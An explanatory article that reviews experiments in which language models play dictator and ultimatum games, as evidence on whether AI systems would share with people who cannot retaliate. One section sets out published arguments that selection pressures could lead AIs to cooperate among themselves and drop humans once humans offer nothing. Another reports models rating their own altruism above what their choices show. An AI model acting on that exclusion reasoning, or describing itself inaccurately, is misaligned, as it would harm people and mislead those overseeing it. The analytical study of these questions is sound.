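# What language models' choices in dictator and ultimatum games show about generosity toward partners who cannot retaliate

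## The two games and why a powerless partner matters

In the dictator game and the ultimatum game, one person divides a sum of money with another. Economists and psychologists have used these experiments since the 1980s to measure how far people depart from pure self-interest. In the ultimatum game the second player can refuse the division, which leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game the second player has no say. More recently, researchers have given the dividing role to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results bear on the AI safety question of whether a system with nothing to gain or fear from people would still give them anything.

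### The rules, and what self-interest predicts

Suppose there is $100 to divide, in whole dollars. In the dictator game, the first player (the dictator) chooses an amount *x* to give the second (the recipient) and keeps 100 − *x*, and the game ends there. The share given is *x*/100. In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) offers *x*, and the second (the responder) accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the money is split as in the dictator game, but if the responder refuses, both players get nothing.

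Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. If each player cares only about their own money, the responder in the ultimatum game, who decides last, should accept any offer of $1 or more, because accepting yields *x* and refusing yields nothing. The proposer can foresee this, so they offer $1 and keep $99. (An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, and a proposer who knew the responder would accept it would offer nothing.) The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The dictator game has only one decision, and the dictator's payoff, 100 − *x*, is largest when *x* is zero, so a self-interested dictator gives nothing.

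Real responders do refuse low offers, so even a selfish proposer's expected payoff is (100 − *x*) multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. Suppose, with invented figures, that responders always refuse $1, accept $20 half the time and always accept $40. Offering $1 then earns the proposer nothing, offering $20 earns $40 on average, and offering $40 earns $60. Of these three offers, a selfish proposer would choose $40. This is strategic giving, which means giving to avoid refusal or punishment, or to gain a later return. A large offer in an ultimatum game is therefore weak evidence of kindness.

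### What people do

In both games, people give more than self-interest predicts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 ultimatum results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Most refusals are of low offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

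The usual benchmark for the dictator game is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis. According to Lehtinen (2024), in *An Outline of the Dictator Game*, dictators in the meta-analysis gave away about 28% on average, and the average was zero in only 6 of 616 experimental treatments. Individual giving varied widely, with about 36% of dictators giving nothing, 17% giving exactly half, and 5% giving everything. Other researchers have since rechecked the analysis, and FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a register of replications, reports that it held up with one important exception, concerning games where the dictator may also take money from the recipient.

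The gap between the two games gives a rough measure of how much ultimatum giving is strategic. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games with real money, found significantly different outcomes, and concluded that fairness alone could not explain what proposers did. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later paper with a much larger sample, found average offers of 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game, and called the difference a "strategic gift". The gap varies considerably by country. For the most economically developed countries, the paper's model predicts offers of 38% in the ultimatum game and 21% in the dictator game. For the least developed, it predicts 42% and 36%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The human average is a convenient benchmark for a language model, but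 it combines populations that behave quite differently.

### Why dictators give

In the standard dictator game, the players are anonymous, they play once, and the recipient cannot respond. Because the dictator has no reason to fear refusal or hope for repayment, researchers read giving in this game as non-strategic. It looks like non-reciprocal generosity, which means giving at a cost to oneself to someone who can neither repay nor punish. But dictators may also give for reasons other than concern for the recipient.

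An alternative explanation is a norm of equal division. *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm* notes that experiments often find few dictators giving just under half, although people who weighed the recipient's gain against their own loss should sometimes choose to give 45%. How common equal splits are also depends on whether others can observe the choice. Both patterns make sense if some dictators want to look fair.

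Some players also want to look fair to themselves. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a dictator game with two options and let some players leave uncertain how their choice would affect the other person. Those players behaved much less generously. In one version, the dictator could click a button to learn the recipient's payoffs at no cost, and many preferred not to know. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test double-blind, so that the experimenters could not connect choices to people, and got the same result. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a steady concern for what the recipient gets.

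A participant who receives $10 and a form for dividing it may well infer that the researcher expects them to give some away. Lehtinen reports that in Engel's data, hiding the dictator's identity from the experimenter had no significant effect on giving by itself, and a weak negative effect after controlling for repeated play. Other changes to the set-up matter more. In a study in Bangladeshi villages that Lehtinen describes, dictators gave 25% of the stake when it was a day's wages and 3.7% when it was about five months' income. Lehtinen still concludes that most dictators value what the recipient gains, and that selfish motives and mistakes cannot account for all the giving. That seems a fair reading, though economists dispute how well giving in the laboratory predicts behavior elsewhere.

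### Cooperation when one side needs nothing

Much human cooperation has a strategic explanation. In the simplest form, which biologists call direct reciprocity, I help you now because you are likely to help me later. If I give up *c* to help you, and you have a probability *p* of later returning help worth *b* to me, I gain on average when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. Reputation works similarly, except that the return comes from third parties. If you have nothing to offer, *b* is zero, and I don't gain by helping you however often we meet.

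*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI. It assumes that AI systems will undergo something like natural selection, because people and eventually other AIs will keep and copy some systems and drop others. Reciprocity with humans would then last only as long as humans could benefit the AIs. The paper compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens because they have no strong reciprocal relationship with them. AIs might well cooperate among themselves and leave humans out. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same argument using gorillas, and adds that human involvement would only slow down AIs that can think hundreds of times faster than people.

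*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that other evolutionary routes to altruism would not help much. Selection for helping relatives would favour AIs that help other AIs, and selection between groups would favour mixed groups of humans and AIs only if the humans added something. The paper also argues that intelligence would bring kindness only if moral truths existed, reason could discover them, they were good for humans, and the AIs acted on them. If this is right, non-reciprocal generosity is the trait to look for, since a much more powerful system would have no other reason to leave people a share.

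The main reply is that evolution produces psychological mechanisms rather than behavior directly, and a mechanism can keep working where it no longer brings any advantage. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, give the example of appetite. A taste for calorie-dense food helped people when such food was scarce, but it now contributes to obesity. They think generosity to strangers has the same kind of history, as when people tip in foreign restaurants they will never revisit or give in dictator games.

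Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, tested the idea in computer simulations. In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs and chose whether to cooperate, which meant giving up some of their own payoff to help their partner. Some pairs would meet only once and others repeatedly, but the agents had only an unreliable cue to tell them apart. Those that cooperated played tit-for-tat, helping in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, for 10,000 generations. In one set of runs, evolution could change how likely an agent was to help when it believed it would never see the partner again. In another, evolution could change how much evidence an agent needed before it formed that belief.

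Agents evolved to help in encounters that were probably one-off, because refusing a long-term partner loses an agent much more than helping a one-off partner does. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, a repeated relationship lasts ten rounds, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a one-off meeting, helping leaves the agent 1 point worse off than refusing. In a repeated relationship, an agent that always helps gains 2 points a round, or 20 in total, while one that always refuses gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterward, a difference of 17. With these illustrative numbers, an agent should help unless it is more than about 94% sure that the meeting is one-off. Krasnow and Delton report that one-off generosity evolved in the vast majority of the conditions they tried, and that in most of the exceptions cooperation failed even between long-term partners.

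Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, rejects this explanation and favors a psychology adapted to social norms. Applying the explanation to AI raises a more basic problem, because every partner in the simulations could repay, and the agents were unsure only whether they would meet that partner again. An AI that knew a person had nothing to offer would not have that uncertainty, so the expected return would no longer favor helping.

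The broader point about mechanisms does carry over. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* allows that reciprocity can rest on a learned habit, without explicit calculation. Developers train today's models on human writing and reward them for answers that people approve of, while people still control the training. A habit of giving learned this way might survive after the reward for it ended. Humans offer some precedent, since many protect animals that will never repay the favor (though many also eat meat from factory farms). But such a habit might not last. The human appetite for sugar has outlived scarcity partly because evolution is slow, whereas developers can retrain a model in weeks, and competition between AI systems could quickly weaken a habit that puts a system at a disadvantage. Neither argument settles how a particular model behaves now, but researchers can measure that.

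### How a language model plays

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns these probabilities from a very large amount of writing. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Some also train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

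To make a model play the dictator game, a researcher writes the rules into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks how much it will give. The researcher may also write a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message and shape how the model behaves, for instance by assigning it a persona, or character. The researcher records the amount in the model's reply as its choice. Since the program usually picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt may produce $50 once and $30 the next time. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times, typically in separate conversations so that the model has no record of its earlier answers, and report the average and the spread.

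Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten language models' choices in the two games. They took the instructions from an earlier ultimatum experiment in Indian villages and changed them as little as possible to make a dictator version. They combined the two games with two levels of starting wealth and five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, for a total of 20 conditions. They told the models to return only a number and ran each prompt 150 times per model at the default temperature, which gave 3,000 answers per model.

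The 150 answers to one prompt all come from a single model, so they are not equivalent to answers from 150 people. They show precisely how that model responds to that wording, but more of them would not show how it responds when the same payoffs are presented in other words or another context. Researchers need to vary the wording, the setting and the stakes before they can claim to have found a disposition, a tendency that holds across all of these.

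The money is also imaginary. For people, this seems to matter more in ultimatum games than in dictator games. Forsythe and colleagues could not replicate their ultimatum results when they did not pay the players, while Engel found no significant difference between dictator games with real and hypothetical money. A model gives up nothing in either game. When it "gives" $40, it only produces text, and any cost to the giver exists only in the prompt's scenario.

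## How much models give in one-shot dictator games

Language models often give away about half of the imaginary money, well above the human average of 28%. Many stay close to an equal split across repeated tests, though some keep more and others regularly give most of it away. An equal split is the hardest result to interpret, because a model could choose it without any concern for the recipient.

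### Early results

The first tests used early ChatGPT models. Brookins and DeBacker (2024) found in *Playing games with GPT* that GPT-3.5 leaned toward fairness in the dictator game even more than people do. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people, mostly students, who had played economic games on the teaching platform MobLab. Each model played each role 30 times. Both tended to be more generous than the average person, as Hedrih (2024) reports in *ChatGPT exhibits higher altruism and cooperativeness than the average human*.

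An earlier study offers limited evidence about where this tendency came from. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, collected short stories in which one character divides something with another, and asked GPT-3 models to choose between a generous split, an equal split and a stingy one. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones favored the equal split more. Models without that training showed no clear trend with size. Chan and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned more of the fair dealing in their training text, but that instruction training also played a crucial role.

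The story also varied in whether it said that the two characters would meet again. Someone who gives strategically should give more to a person they will meet again, but this detail made no significant difference to the models' choices. Either the models were not giving strategically, or they largely ignored that part of the story.

### Eight models and ten wordings

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, suspected that earlier results depended on the particular prompts, so they ran a more thorough test. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each one ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. In a typical version, the model had to assume that it had $10 and decide how to divide it between itself and a participant. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight variations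 of each. Some system prompts were empty or very short, such as one describing the model as a helpful assistant, and others were the long instructions used in the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice.

Studies have good reason to use many wordings, because a pattern that looks like a rule about money may hold only for the prompts tested. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, studied five models in seven economic tasks, including the dictator game. They fitted a simple statistical model to a language model's choices under some wordings, with only the payoffs as input, then used it to predict choices under a new wording with the same payoffs. Its predictions were often worse than those of a statistical model fitted directly to the new wording.

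*Benevolent Dictators?* tested eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Some of these are small, and the rest now have newer versions. Most of the models typically chose a 50/50 split, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. Unequal splits usually favored the partner, and Grok, Gemini and Llama frequently gave away most of the money. Qwen was the exception and leaned toward keeping the money more often than the others did.

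DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to a 50/50 split in every condition, while Gemini's answers varied widely. Unlike people, Gemini gave away a larger share when the amount was larger. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so a consistent concern for the recipient cannot explain the difference.

Short system prompts had little effect, except on Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt pushed several models toward giving more, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok's prompt did the same for those two. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Since companies write such prompts for general use, a model may be more or less generous in a company's app than in a researcher's test without a system prompt.

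One weakness of the study is how it turned answers into numbers. Each model replied in its own words, then read its reply and recorded how much it had kept and given, or marked the reply as a refusal. Einwiller and colleagues excluded refusals and unusable answers. If a model sometimes swapped the two figures, an equal split would look the same, but a model that kept $8 of the $10 would appear to have given $8. The finding that most answers center on half is therefore more reliable than the finding that the exceptions lean toward generosity. Having a different model or a person check a sample of the replies would reduce this worry.

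### What an equal split could mean

Einwiller and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the equal splits. Training may have biased the models, they may have no self-interest or goals of their own, or they may rely too much on fairness as a safe answer. The amounts alone don't show which explanation is right, because any of them could lead a model to give $50 out of $100.

One possible reason to give half is concern for the recipient. If the giver cares about the recipient as much as about itself, and each extra dollar is worth a little less to a person than the one before, then moving a dollar from the richer side to the poorer side does more good than harm until both have $50.

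Another is a rule of equal division. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory from research on people, in which a dictator who gives less than the expected half suffers a psychological cost. The cost depends on how far the gift falls short and on how strongly the person tends to follow rules. In a simple version of this idea, a dictator who gives *x* dollars, up to 50, ends up with a value of

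100 − *x* − *k*(50 − *x*),

where *k* is how much each missing dollar bothers them. If *k* is greater than 1, the best choice is to give $50. If *k* is less than 1, the best choice is to give nothing. The recipient's welfare does not appear anywhere in the formula, yet a strong rule-follower gives exactly as much as someone who cares about both people equally.

A model might also answer $50 because it looks safe. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, and few people would object to an equal split, while keeping everything looks greedy and giving everything away may look odd. Chan and colleagues found that instruction training was important, which fits this explanation but would also fit if the training had given the models a more general tendency to help others.

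Finally, the model may be giving what it expects a person to give. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 correctly predicted the broad patterns of people's behavior in several kinds of dictator game, but it overestimated how often people act altruistically and underestimated how often they act out of self-interest. A model that imitated the people in these predictions would give more than real people do.

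Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing what a gift is worth. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment but multiplied the donation by a factor that they varied. Suppose the model has $100 and the recipient gets $3 for every dollar given. If the model wants equal outcomes, it should give $25, which leaves both sides with $75. If it wants the recipient to do well, it should usually give more than it would without the multiplier, since helping is now cheaper. If it chooses half because that number stands out, which economists call a focal point, it should still give $50.

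Dodivers and Rafai concluded that GPT-3.5's donations reflected a focal point and that the earlier study was wrong to interpret them as fairness. So at least some of the early evidence for generosity in models showed only a tendency to choose the number 50. The choices of GPT-4o, a more advanced model, fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality.

The test cannot rule out every alternative, because some altruists would also give $50 whatever the multiplier. For example, suppose a giver maximizes log(100 − *x*) + log(*mx*), where *x* is the gift and *m* is the multiplier. Since log(*mx*) equals log(*m*) + log(*x*), *m* only adds a constant, and the best gift is always $50. GPT-4o's choices might also be the ones human raters would approve of. Still, varying the multiplier is much more informative than collecting another hundred equal splits.

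### Taking the equal split away

In the pilot study for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), models could favor themselves, favor others or choose a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time, which made it impossible to tell them apart. For the main study, Andric removed that option and gave 24 models 17 scenarios with two options each. The models had to answer with a single letter, and Andric ran each scenario three times.

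On average, models chose the option that favored others 65.6% of the time, with rates from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%. Small differences between models mean very little, because a different answer to a single scenario would move a model's score by about 6 percentage points. The repeats probably added little information, since Andric used a temperature close to zero.

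The 65.6% also doesn't measure what share of their money models gave away. Only two of the five categories, containing eight of the 17 scenarios, are illustrated by a choice about money. The examples for the others include whether to help a neighbor move house on a free Saturday, share an insight with colleagues while competing for a promotion, or swim out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help. In the drowning case, the supposedly selfish answer may be good advice, since an untrained rescuer can easily drown too.

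Even the money questions measure different things. In one, the model chooses between keeping $100 and donating all of it. In another, it chooses between anonymously keeping all of $10 and splitting it equally, and the equal split counts as the altruistic answer. A model that chose solely on equality would always split the $10 but would have no basis for choosing in the $100 question, since one side gets everything either way. Averaging the two kinds of question hides whether a model that gives half does so out of generosity or a preference for equality.

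The prompts also told the model that it was advising a friend. Andric did this to discourage evasive answers, and acknowledges that it changes what the test measures. In a dictator game the giver bears the cost, at least within the scenario, but here the model recommends how much of the friend's money to give away. It might recommend giving more because the money isn't its own, or less because developers train assistants to look after the person they are talking to. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

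Andric then compared the models' choices with their self-descriptions. Each model rated its agreement with 15 statements about its own altruism on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, or 77.5% on a scale from 0% to 100%, which is about 12 percentage points higher than the average for actual choices. For 18 of the 24 models, the self-rating exceeded the score for choices by more than 5 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with 89% for its self-rating and 56% for its choices. Llama 3.1 8B rated itself lower than its choices, at 45% compared with 62%.

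I would be wary of treating these as the same kind of percentage.

A model whose self-ratings averaged 6 would score 83%, but that does not mean it will choose the altruistic option 83% of the time. A fairer test is whether models that describe themselves as more altruistic also make more altruistic choices. The correlation was 0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only 24 models. The study is too small to show that self-description and choice are unrelated, but it gives little reason to rely on a model's own account of its generosity.

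### What an average can hide

Average gifts can mislead even when the game is a true dictator game. Consider three invented models that each divide $100 a hundred times:

| | Gives $0 | Gives $50 | Gives $100 | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 times | 100 times | 0 times | $50 |
| Model B | 50 times | 0 times | 50 times | $50 |
| Model C | 40 times | 20 times | 40 times | $50 |

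All three models give $50 on average, and the median is also $50 for each, but Model B gives nothing to half of its recipients and Model C gives nothing to 40%. The share of zeros may matter more than the average to someone who depends entirely on the model's decision.

Model B's answers might vary because it chooses at random each time, or because it always gives nothing under five wordings and everything under the other five. In the second case, the wording completely determines its answer, so its hundred answers amount to only ten separate observations.

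*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested whether negative judgments of a person affect how much that person receives. Participants had 30 cents and could share any amount with "Person X", who was either "Bayesian" (reasoning from statistical probabilities) or "egalitarian". Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave the Bayesian nothing and the egalitarian 15 cents. Its average gift, weighting the two conditions equally, was 7.5 cents, or 25% of the money. This is close to the human average in ordinary dictator games, but the model never gave 7.5 cents. GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents in both conditions.

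Like Claude, the human participants in this experiment had medians of zero and 15 cents. But an equal split with one kind of recipient did not guarantee that the other kind would receive anything.

### Newer models

Most of the amounts above come from models that newer ones have replaced, and the more recent evidence is mixed. Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, four were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models with freely downloadable weights that can each run on a single consumer graphics card. None of the 12 had an average in the dictator game that fell reliably within 5 percentage points of the human average, which was the study's standard for matching people. In the study's other games, the models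 differed so widely that Bin Tareaf warns against drawing conclusions about language models in general from any single model.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests several models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a set of games that includes the dictator game. It uses human records from MobLab, the platform in Mei's study. However, the task is to simulate how a population of people would play. A model could do this very well and still give a completely different amount when playing for itself.

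The score measures how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. Suppose half of a group of people give nothing and half give $50, while a model predicts that everyone gives $25. The averages are identical, but every answer is off by $25. Huang and colleagues found that, across their tasks, general-purpose models predicted average human behavior more accurately than models trained specially on behavioral data, but underestimated how much people differ. Engel's meta-analysis found that those differences are large in the dictator game.

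## Whether offers change when the partner can refuse

A model that gives $50 in a dictator game may be following a rule it would apply to any division of money. One way to check is to run the same model in an ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse the offer. If the model offers more in that game, it is probably taking the threat of refusal into account. In the largest comparison so far, half of the models offered more when the responder could refuse, and half offered less. Neither generosity nor self-interest easily explains the lower offers.

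### Subtracting one game from the other

On average, people give roughly 28% in dictator games and offer roughly 40% in ultimatum games, which puts strategic giving at about 12 percentage points. The gap varies widely between people. It is 40 points for someone who gives nothing as a dictator but offers 40% as a proposer, and zero for someone who always splits equally.

Now take a model that gives 50% in both games. The subtraction puts its strategic giving at zero, but this doesn't mean that the model ignores the threat. Responders rarely refuse an equal split, so a proposer who already wants to give half has no reason to add anything. As a rough approximation, suppose that a player would give *D* without any threat, and that *A* is the offer that would earn a selfish proposer the most. If the player offers whichever is larger, the gap is

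max(0, *A* − *D*).

When *A* is 40, the gap is 40 for a player with a *D* of zero, 12 for a *D* of 28, and zero for a *D* of 50. Giving 50% in both games therefore doesn't show whether a model takes the possibility of refusal into account. Under this rule, no player should offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

### Ten models in both games

Polachek and colleagues' results allow this comparison for ten models. The table averages those results across stakes and wealth levels, weighting each stake equally.

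| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
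| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

Two of the model names are doubtful. The paper's text has GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but its list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Only the first five models offered more when the responder could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at the highest stake. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to textbook self-interest. It gave nothing in almost all of its dictator answers, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. It writes out its reasoning before answering, which shows why it sometimes offered more. In one example with 20 rupees to divide, it wrote that people often refuse offers below 20%, discussed offering 3 or 4 rupees, and then offered 5, which is clear strategic giving.

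The size of the gap can depend heavily on the stake. GPT-5.1's ultimatum offers stayed between 42% and 50%, but its dictator gifts fell from 46% at 20 rupees to 13% at 2,000, then rose to 47% at 200,000. The gap, which estimates strategic giving, was 4 points at 20 rupees, 30 at 2,000 and 1 at 200,000. A study using only one of these stakes could have concluded that the model was highly strategic or not strategic at all.

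### Why half of the models offered less

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models fail to distinguish a game with retaliation from a game without it. But when refusal became possible, GPT-4 lowered its offer from 49% to 22% instead of raising it. A model that could not tell the games apart should give about the same amount in both, so GPT-4 was clearly responding to some difference between the prompts.

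Unconditional fairness also fails to explain lower offers to partners who can refuse, since a model that always splits fairly should not offer less when its partner gains that power. This explanation fits Sonnet 4.5 best, because its average dictator gift and average ultimatum offer are only 4 percentage points apart. But those averages combine opposite results at different stakes. At 2,000 rupees, Sonnet always gave 20% as dictator and always offered 40% as proposer, which is the strategic pattern of offering more when the partner can refuse. At 200 rupees, it always gave 50% as dictator and always offered 40% as proposer.

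The prompts better explain the largest negative gaps. The original Indian village experiment was designed to produce low offers, so that it could show how responders reacted to them. Both prompts tell the player that the lowest offer brings in the most money. The ultimatum prompt also includes the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that follows this argument has little reason to expect a refusal.

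The dictator prompt kept some wording from the ultimatum game. It gave the model the role of "proposer", asked it to propose a split, and once called the other player "the responder". These words might prompt a model to offer the 40% to 50% that people usually offer in ultimatum games. The wording could have raised the dictator gifts and lowered the ultimatum offers, even in a model that understood both sets of rules. Comparing several wordings would test this, but the study used only one.

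Every prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version of the ultimatum prompt repeated this instruction near the end. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points, as much as the gap between its dictator and ultimatum offers. It raised GPT-4's offers by 15 points and lowered Sonnet's by 7. If repeating one instruction can change offers as much as letting the partner refuse, the gap between the games is a poor measure of how strategically these models behave.

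The instructions seem to have affected people too. The villagers offered 19% on average, about half of what proposers usually offer. None of them played the dictator version, so there is no human gap between the two versions to compare with the models' gaps under this wording.

Requiring models to answer with only a number may also have affected their offers. Judging how likely a responder is to refuse takes several steps, and a model that cannot write them out may default to a familiar number. This could explain why a model ignored the possibility of refusal, but not why it offered less because the responder could refuse.

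Changing what a responder receives for refusing tests more directly whether models understand refusal. Bin Tareaf did this with the same 12 small models, now as responders. In one version, a responder received 40 points out of 100 for refusing, so to maximize its points it should refuse any offer below 40. Each model faced a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold correctly.

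The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people often use in the ordinary game. Gemma 2 refused nearly everything in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns more points. So Polachek and colleagues' explanation is plausible for some small models. It would be more convincing for the larger models they tested if those had failed a test like this one.

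### Offers of more than half

Giving away more than half looks generous in a dictator game, but in an ultimatum game it may come from overestimating the risk of refusal. In the University of Chicago working paper *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person. The responder was either a human or another AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times and asked for a short rationale with each offer.

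Some models maximized their payoff by offering very little, some made offers close to those people make, and others gave away well over half. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. In between were Gemma 3 27B at 23%, a smaller model trained from DeepSeek-R1 at 33%, Llama 3.3 70B at 44% and Mistral 7B at 62%.

The same model could switch between patterns. By the paper's estimate for a $10 stake, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person facing an AI. As the stakes rose, four models, including both Llamas, offered a smaller share, Gemma offered a larger one, and GPT-5 mini offered nearly the same share.

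Four models also offered more to humans than to AIs, by between 7 and 27 percentage points. A selfish proposer would do the same because people often refuse low offers, so the difference need not reflect kindness toward people. GPT-5 mini offered people about 7 points more than it offered AIs, and when it played the responder, the lowest offer it would accept averaged 0.2%. A proposer that expects other AIs to accept equally low offers needs to offer them almost nothing. Gemma, by contrast, offered humans 24 points less than it offered AIs.

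Araujo and Uhlig then estimated how much money each proposer gave up. They assumed that humans refuse any offer below 25% of the total, and that an AI responder has the threshold the model gave when it played that role. A proposer splitting $100 with a human can therefore keep at most $75. Offering $50 forgoes a third of that, and offering $20 forgoes all of it because the human refuses.

The models usually forwent more money when the responder was human. Araujo and Uhlig see this as a possible sign that training has made them too accommodating, but offering too little also counts as forgoing money in this calculation. When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it forwent about 8% against AIs and 60% against humans, and its offers to humans averaged less than 20%. Gemma forwent everything when it advised one person facing another, because it recommended offering almost nothing. These figures show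 that the models were poor at making money, but they don't measure generosity. In one exception to the overall pattern, the DeepSeek model forwent much less against humans than against AIs when it advised a person.

In many of the rationales, refusal is the main danger and a bigger offer is protection against it, which may explain the very large offers. One rationale from Mistral was that a person should keep $1 and give an AI $9 because this made a payoff above zero more likely. In the abstract of a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig state that these apparently altruistic offers reflect the risk of refusal. If so, the offers are strategic, but the strategy is a bad one. For example, if a responder accepts $50 out of $100 with 99% probability and always accepts $90, offering $50 earns the proposer $49.50 on average, while offering $90 earns $10.

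Rationales are imperfect evidence of why a model chose an amount, as the original paper warns. The models had to write the rationale before the amount, so it could have influenced the choice, but a model can also write a plausible justification that had little to do with its answer. A better test would be to run the same prompts as a dictator game, where the partner cannot refuse. If Mistral makes large offers to avoid refusal, its offers should shrink. If they stay just as large, another explanation is more likely, such as generosity or a habit of deferring to the other side. The study did not include a dictator game, so the reason for the large offers remains unclear.

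The extreme offers may also be limited to certain models. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and two versions of Gemini. Their average offers all fell between 30% and 47%, and each chatbot offered more to human responders than to AIs. Gu suggests that training on human feedback has led the models to behave as if they were human. But the experiment did not vary the training, and a selfish proposer who expected people to refuse low offers might make offers in the same range.

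### Sharing with those who would have shared

A giver may share to avoid refusal, or share regardless of what the partner does. A third possibility is to share only with someone who would have shared in the giver's position. The recipient then has no power over the decision, but their own principles still affect what they get.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studied sharing in a tournament where each player was a short written strategy that the others could read. The dictator either split 60 units equally or took everything, and its decision could depend on the recipient's strategy. For example, a strategy called Mirror shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played each other and copies of themselves, in both roles.

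Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and valued *v* units at ln(1 + *v*). Taking all 60 units is worth ln 61, or about 4.11, to the dictator and nothing to the recipient. Sharing gives each player 30 units, worth ln 31, or about 3.43. The dictator loses 0.68 by sharing and the recipient gains 3.43, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

| Strategy | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
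|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The counts include each strategy's game against its own copy. A strategy that never shared and never received a share would score 9 × 4.11, about 37.0. Mirror loses 8 × 0.68 by sharing and gains 8 × 3.43 from others, so it scores 59.1, the highest of the nine. The strategy that always shares does worse because several others take from it, including one that punishes anyone who shares with takers.

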